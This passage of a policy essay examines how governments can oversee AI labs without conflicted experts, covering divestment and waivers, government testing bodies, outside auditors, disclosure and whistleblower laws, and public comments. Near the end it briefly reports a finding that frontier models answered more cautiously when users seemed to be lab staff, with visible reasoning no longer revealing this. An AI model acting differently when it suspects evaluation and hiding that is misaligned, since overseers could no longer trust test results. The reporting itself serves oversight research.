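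Divestment lets the expert take part in decisions that would otherwise pose a conflict, so it makes more sense for senior posts. But the expert has to weigh the financial loss when deciding whether to take the job. If the researcher's 9,000 shares rose by half after the sale, the researcher would miss a gain of about $374,000 (almost two years' pay at the top of the ordinary federal scale), less whatever the replacement investments earned. Tax relief reduces the cost of selling but doesn't replace the lost gain. Putting the shares in a blind trust, where someone else manages them, doesn't remove the conflict until the trustee sells them, because the official knows which shares went in.

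One-year rules and cooling-off periods deprive the government of recent knowledge. A lab engineer knows most about their old employer's models on the day they leave, and a year later some of that knowledge is out of date. If the agency keeps the engineer off those models entirely, it wastes much of the expertise it hired them for. It could instead authorise them to explain how the lab's systems work while someone else grades the results.

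A waiver lets the government use all of an expert's knowledge but leaves the conflict of interest fully in place. Waivers are hard to ration, as the FDA's experience shows. Congress capped their number in 2007 and dropped the cap in 2012, after complaints that panels were short of members. Narrow waivers seem better than a cap. Each could name the task, state the holding in dollars, expire after a few months and require the ethics office's consent. The White House could have given Sacks such waivers for particular decisions, although he would have needed a great many.

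Governments can still hear from experts whose conflicts are too large for a waiver. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which assesses whether substances cause cancer, sometimes invites specialists with conflicts to share what they know at its meetings, but they don't write the evaluation or help reach the verdict. A government could similarly call engineers from AI labs as outside witnesses. The US government couldn't hire them on those terms, because 18 USC 208 treats an employee's advice as participation in the matter.

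## Ways for governments to depend less on company staff

When a conflict-of-interest rule works, the government often loses an expert and needs other ways to get the same knowledge. It can test models itself, rely on outside auditors, make companies disclose information and protect employees who report problems, or ask the public for evidence. Each option provides different knowledge and makes the government depend on someone new.

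### Government testers

A public testing body can find out what a model does, and its staff can judge whether a lab's logs support the lab's claims. In the United States this is CAISI's job. (In 2026 the Trump administration, which now calls AI "super intelligence", renamed it CAISSI.)

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including a government loan. If each tester costs $250,000 a year including benefits and overheads, $15 million would pay for 60 testers and leave nothing for computers.

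Labs decide whether CAISI sees their models, and a lab that dislikes the tests can stop taking part. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that companies may submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release under a framework the White House discussed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August 2026.

Nobody has to act on CAISI's results either. CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 days before Anthropic switched the model off in June, but Transformer found little sign that CAISI's work affected the decision. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* names the officials who had the most say on AI that month, including the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the president's chief of staff. The treasury secretary, who took Amazon's warning, doesn't directly oversee AI testing.

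In November CAISI still had no permanent director. Chris Fall had resigned in July, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. Congress had been asking since August why the center no longer published its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

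A tester who owns no shares in an AI company and wants no job at one can still come under political pressure. The White House can influence CAISI's leadership and publications, and it might want a friendly company's model on sale or a reason to punish a company it dislikes. A company with friends in the White House may therefore influence testers it has never paid.

Publishing test results gives testers some protection, because officials can overrule a published finding but can't hide it. The US road safety agency, for example, crash-tests cars and publishes the data.

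Transformer reports that a House bill from mid-2026 would write CAISI's tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million, and that a broader draft would authorise $100 million. A legal mandate would make CAISI harder to sideline, though the administration would still choose its director. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The company has an interest in this, since customers may trust its models more if a well-funded public body has tested them.

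Britain pays its testers well but gives them no powers, while the EU has strong powers and modest pay.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for technical staff | Up to $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale in 2025 | Up to about £145,000 in 2025 job advertisements | From roughly €4,000 a month for contract specialists |
| Access to models | By agreement with the labs | By agreement with the labs | The Commission can demand it |
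| Power over a risky model | None | None | The Commission can order limits or a withdrawal, and fine the maker |

More than half of the British institute's top salary is a special allowance for technical talent, which lets it pay far above normal civil service rates. Although the institute lacks powers, it has influence because it shares its findings with regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

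The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2026. It can request access to a model's source code and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission's AI Office can make little use of source code without staff who can read it, and such people can earn several times as much at an AI lab. The office's testers also have political superiors, because the office is part of the Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States and wants European AI companies to grow.

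### Outside auditors

Auditors examine how a company works as well as what its models do. They might check, for example, whether staff run the tests the company's safety policy promises. Using auditors spares the government the cost of hiring the experts itself, but it must then rely on the auditors' honesty, which depends on who chooses and pays them.

Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control it calls for: internal safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives all the reports. In December the companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according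 to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the accord sets a deadline for hiring an auditor but not for the auditor to finish. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Companies made similar promises to the Biden White House in 2023, and O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that those didn't settle who would do the auditing either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the new accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI audits, so it would gain from a rule that only accredited firms could do them.

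#### What financial auditing teaches

Companies have long paid the accountants who check their books. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and both firms collapsed. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, which supports AI audits, cites the case as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor, but fear of ruin didn't stop Andersen. Enron's fees were under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but they mattered a great deal to the Houston partners who ran the audit.

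Congress tightened the rules in 2002. Auditors of listed companies may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, the lead partner must change every five years, and a committee of independent board members, rather than management, hires the auditor. A public board also inspects the auditors' work. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence for some part of their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed, though the inspectors choose many audits because those audits look risky. The White House accord has a similar board committee but no public inspector.

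Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), describes an experiment in which a random group of plants neither chose nor paid their auditors. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, we can't tell from this experiment how much the source of the money mattered on its own.

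A government could copy this by charging frontier labs a fee and assigning them auditors. Preventing labs from choosing their own auditors would matter even more than in accounting because there are so few labs. An auditor that earned its income equally from all six signatories would lose a sixth of it if one left. But officials would then decide which auditors get the work, which would give auditors a reason to please officials instead.

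#### State laws and an industry body

In July 2026, Illinois passed the first US state law to require audits of frontier AI. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor therefore can't own shares in the developer, but can still depend on its fees. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest developers covered.

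A new California law sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering AI audits, while another starts work on standards for them, according to the Transparency Coalition. Standards matter because two honest auditors could now examine the same lab and reach different verdicts. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audits in fields from finance to nursing homes and found that nearly all had specific standards and all gave the auditors some access to confidential information.

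*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a joint body that would test models before release. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices US brokers using their money and is supervised by a government agency. No single lab could fire such a tester, but the labs would fund it together, and they may all prefer lenient tests.

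#### Auditors inside the labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about the same access as the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish what they find. Two experts criticized the plan in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warned that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks end up as friends of the people they should criticize. The law professor Lilian Edwards called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic could remove secrets from the published findings. Amodei said it couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavorable, but Chiodo and Edwards distrust that promise.

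Chiodo thinks that auditors need access to people more than to documents. Auditors learn more if they meet the engineers, but those who meet them every day may come to share their views. Rotating the auditors every year or two would limit their friendships with the engineers, but it would require training new auditors.

Auditing firms also have to recruit from the same pool of experts as everyone else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of auditors' interests, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and labs, and limits on selling other services to the audited company. Auditors may also have ties that don't involve a lab. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism.

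### Required reports and protected employees

Governments can also require companies to disclose information. This takes little government work, since the company writes the disclosure, and it can reveal information that no outside test would. But the government still depends on the company's account of itself.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new model when they release it. They must normally tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only inside the company. These summaries may be the most valuable disclosure, because outsiders can't test those models.

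California can't easily tell whether developers' reports are true. According to the law firm Akerman, neither California nor New York, which has a similar law, yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Cooley (2026) makes a similar point about the parts of the EU's AI Act that rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. The Act requires makers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Unlike the two states, the European Commission can follow up a doubtful report by demanding documents or running its own test.

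A legal right to documents is of little use if the company never wrote them. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen. A lab that must record each test at the time will also find it harder to deny later that it ran the test.

Employees can fill some of the gaps, because a regulator can only request documents it suspects exist. An employee may know about things nobody has thought to ask about, as some of Boeing's designees did before the 737 MAX crashes.

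California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, whether to the authorities or to managers who can investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever files a report monthly updates on their response. These protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did, might not qualify, though the state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law.

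Illinois modeled its law partly on SB 53 and strengthened the internal reporting rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has an online tool for anonymous reports.

Employees who are protected from dismissal may still hesitate to report a problem, because a damaging report could lower the value of their own shares. Others may report too readily because they are angry with a manager or have misunderstood a test. A regulator should therefore treat a report as a reason to investigate, and it needs staff or auditors who can do so.

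### Public comments

Asking the public for evidence costs the government very little, and companies, universities and campaigners can all reply. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner worried that industry would overwhelm officials with technical detail. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared commenters while controlling for comment length.

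| Commenter | Citations in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, relative to business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | About 8 times as many |
| Civil society group | 9.3 | More than 3 times as many |
| Government body | 8.6 | More than 5 times as many |
| Trade association | 6.7 | About the same |
| Business | 4.0 | – |
| Individual | 2.5 | About 0.6 times as many |

Businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organisation, and most of what they cited was websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that the idea that industry can capture regulators through information in public comments alone has little support. Trade associations, which usually speak for industry, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses, so companies may leave some of the formal argument to them.

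Commenters of every kind cited their own work. More than half of the organisations did so at least once, but 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations. The 38 included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. When a comment has a long list of sources, officials should check how many come from the group that sent it, whichever side it is on.

The study measured citations, which are a poor guide to how much an official learns from a comment. A lab could describe an unpublished test in a paragraph with no citations, and that might be more useful than ten references to papers the agency already has. The researchers also removed reports attached to comments, where companies may put much of their technical material. The study doesn't show whose requests agencies adopted, either. It cites another researcher's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies'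 citations of comments came with no change to the binding text.

Public comments are a good source of published research and legal argument, most of it from outside the companies. But governments can't use them to make a lab reveal how it trained a model or which tests the model failed. They also favor groups that can pay someone to write them.

### Whether outsiders can keep up

The main objection to all these methods is that outsiders will always know less about a model than the staff who built it. A lab's staff work with a model for months during development, whereas a government tester may get 30 days. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, which would make a thorough audit almost as demanding as the development itself.

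People usually reply that checking a claim can take much less knowledge than making it. In 2018 two outside researchers, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photo. They needed 1,270 photos and the access that any customer could get, and found that the programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. According to Raji and colleagues, the experts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, had been testing facial recognition for years without measuring such differences. When the institute did measure them, after Buolamwini and Gebru's study, it found that some people of Asian and African American descent were up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified.

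Outside testing works well when a company's claim is specific, such as a stated failure rate. Suppose a lab says that its filter lets through fewer than one in 1,000 requests of a certain harmful kind. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the filter would have only about a 5% chance of blocking all of 3,000 random requests of that kind. An outsider who sends that many and gets none through therefore has good evidence for the lab's claim, without knowing how the filter works.

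Testing is a poor way to check a lab's claim that a model can't do something dangerous. Attackers don't choose their requests at random, and a tester who fails to break a model may have missed a prompt that the lab's own staff would know to try. The tests may also misrepresent how the model normally behaves. According to Krywko, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models gave more cautious answers when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but the newer models' visible reasoning no longer showed that they had recognised the user.

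Compared with company staff, outsiders know least about a lab's plans, such as which releases a new rule would delay. Officials can't learn these plans from tests or public comments, so they will still have to ask the lab. But they can get the answer in writing and compare it with what the lab does once the rule is in force.
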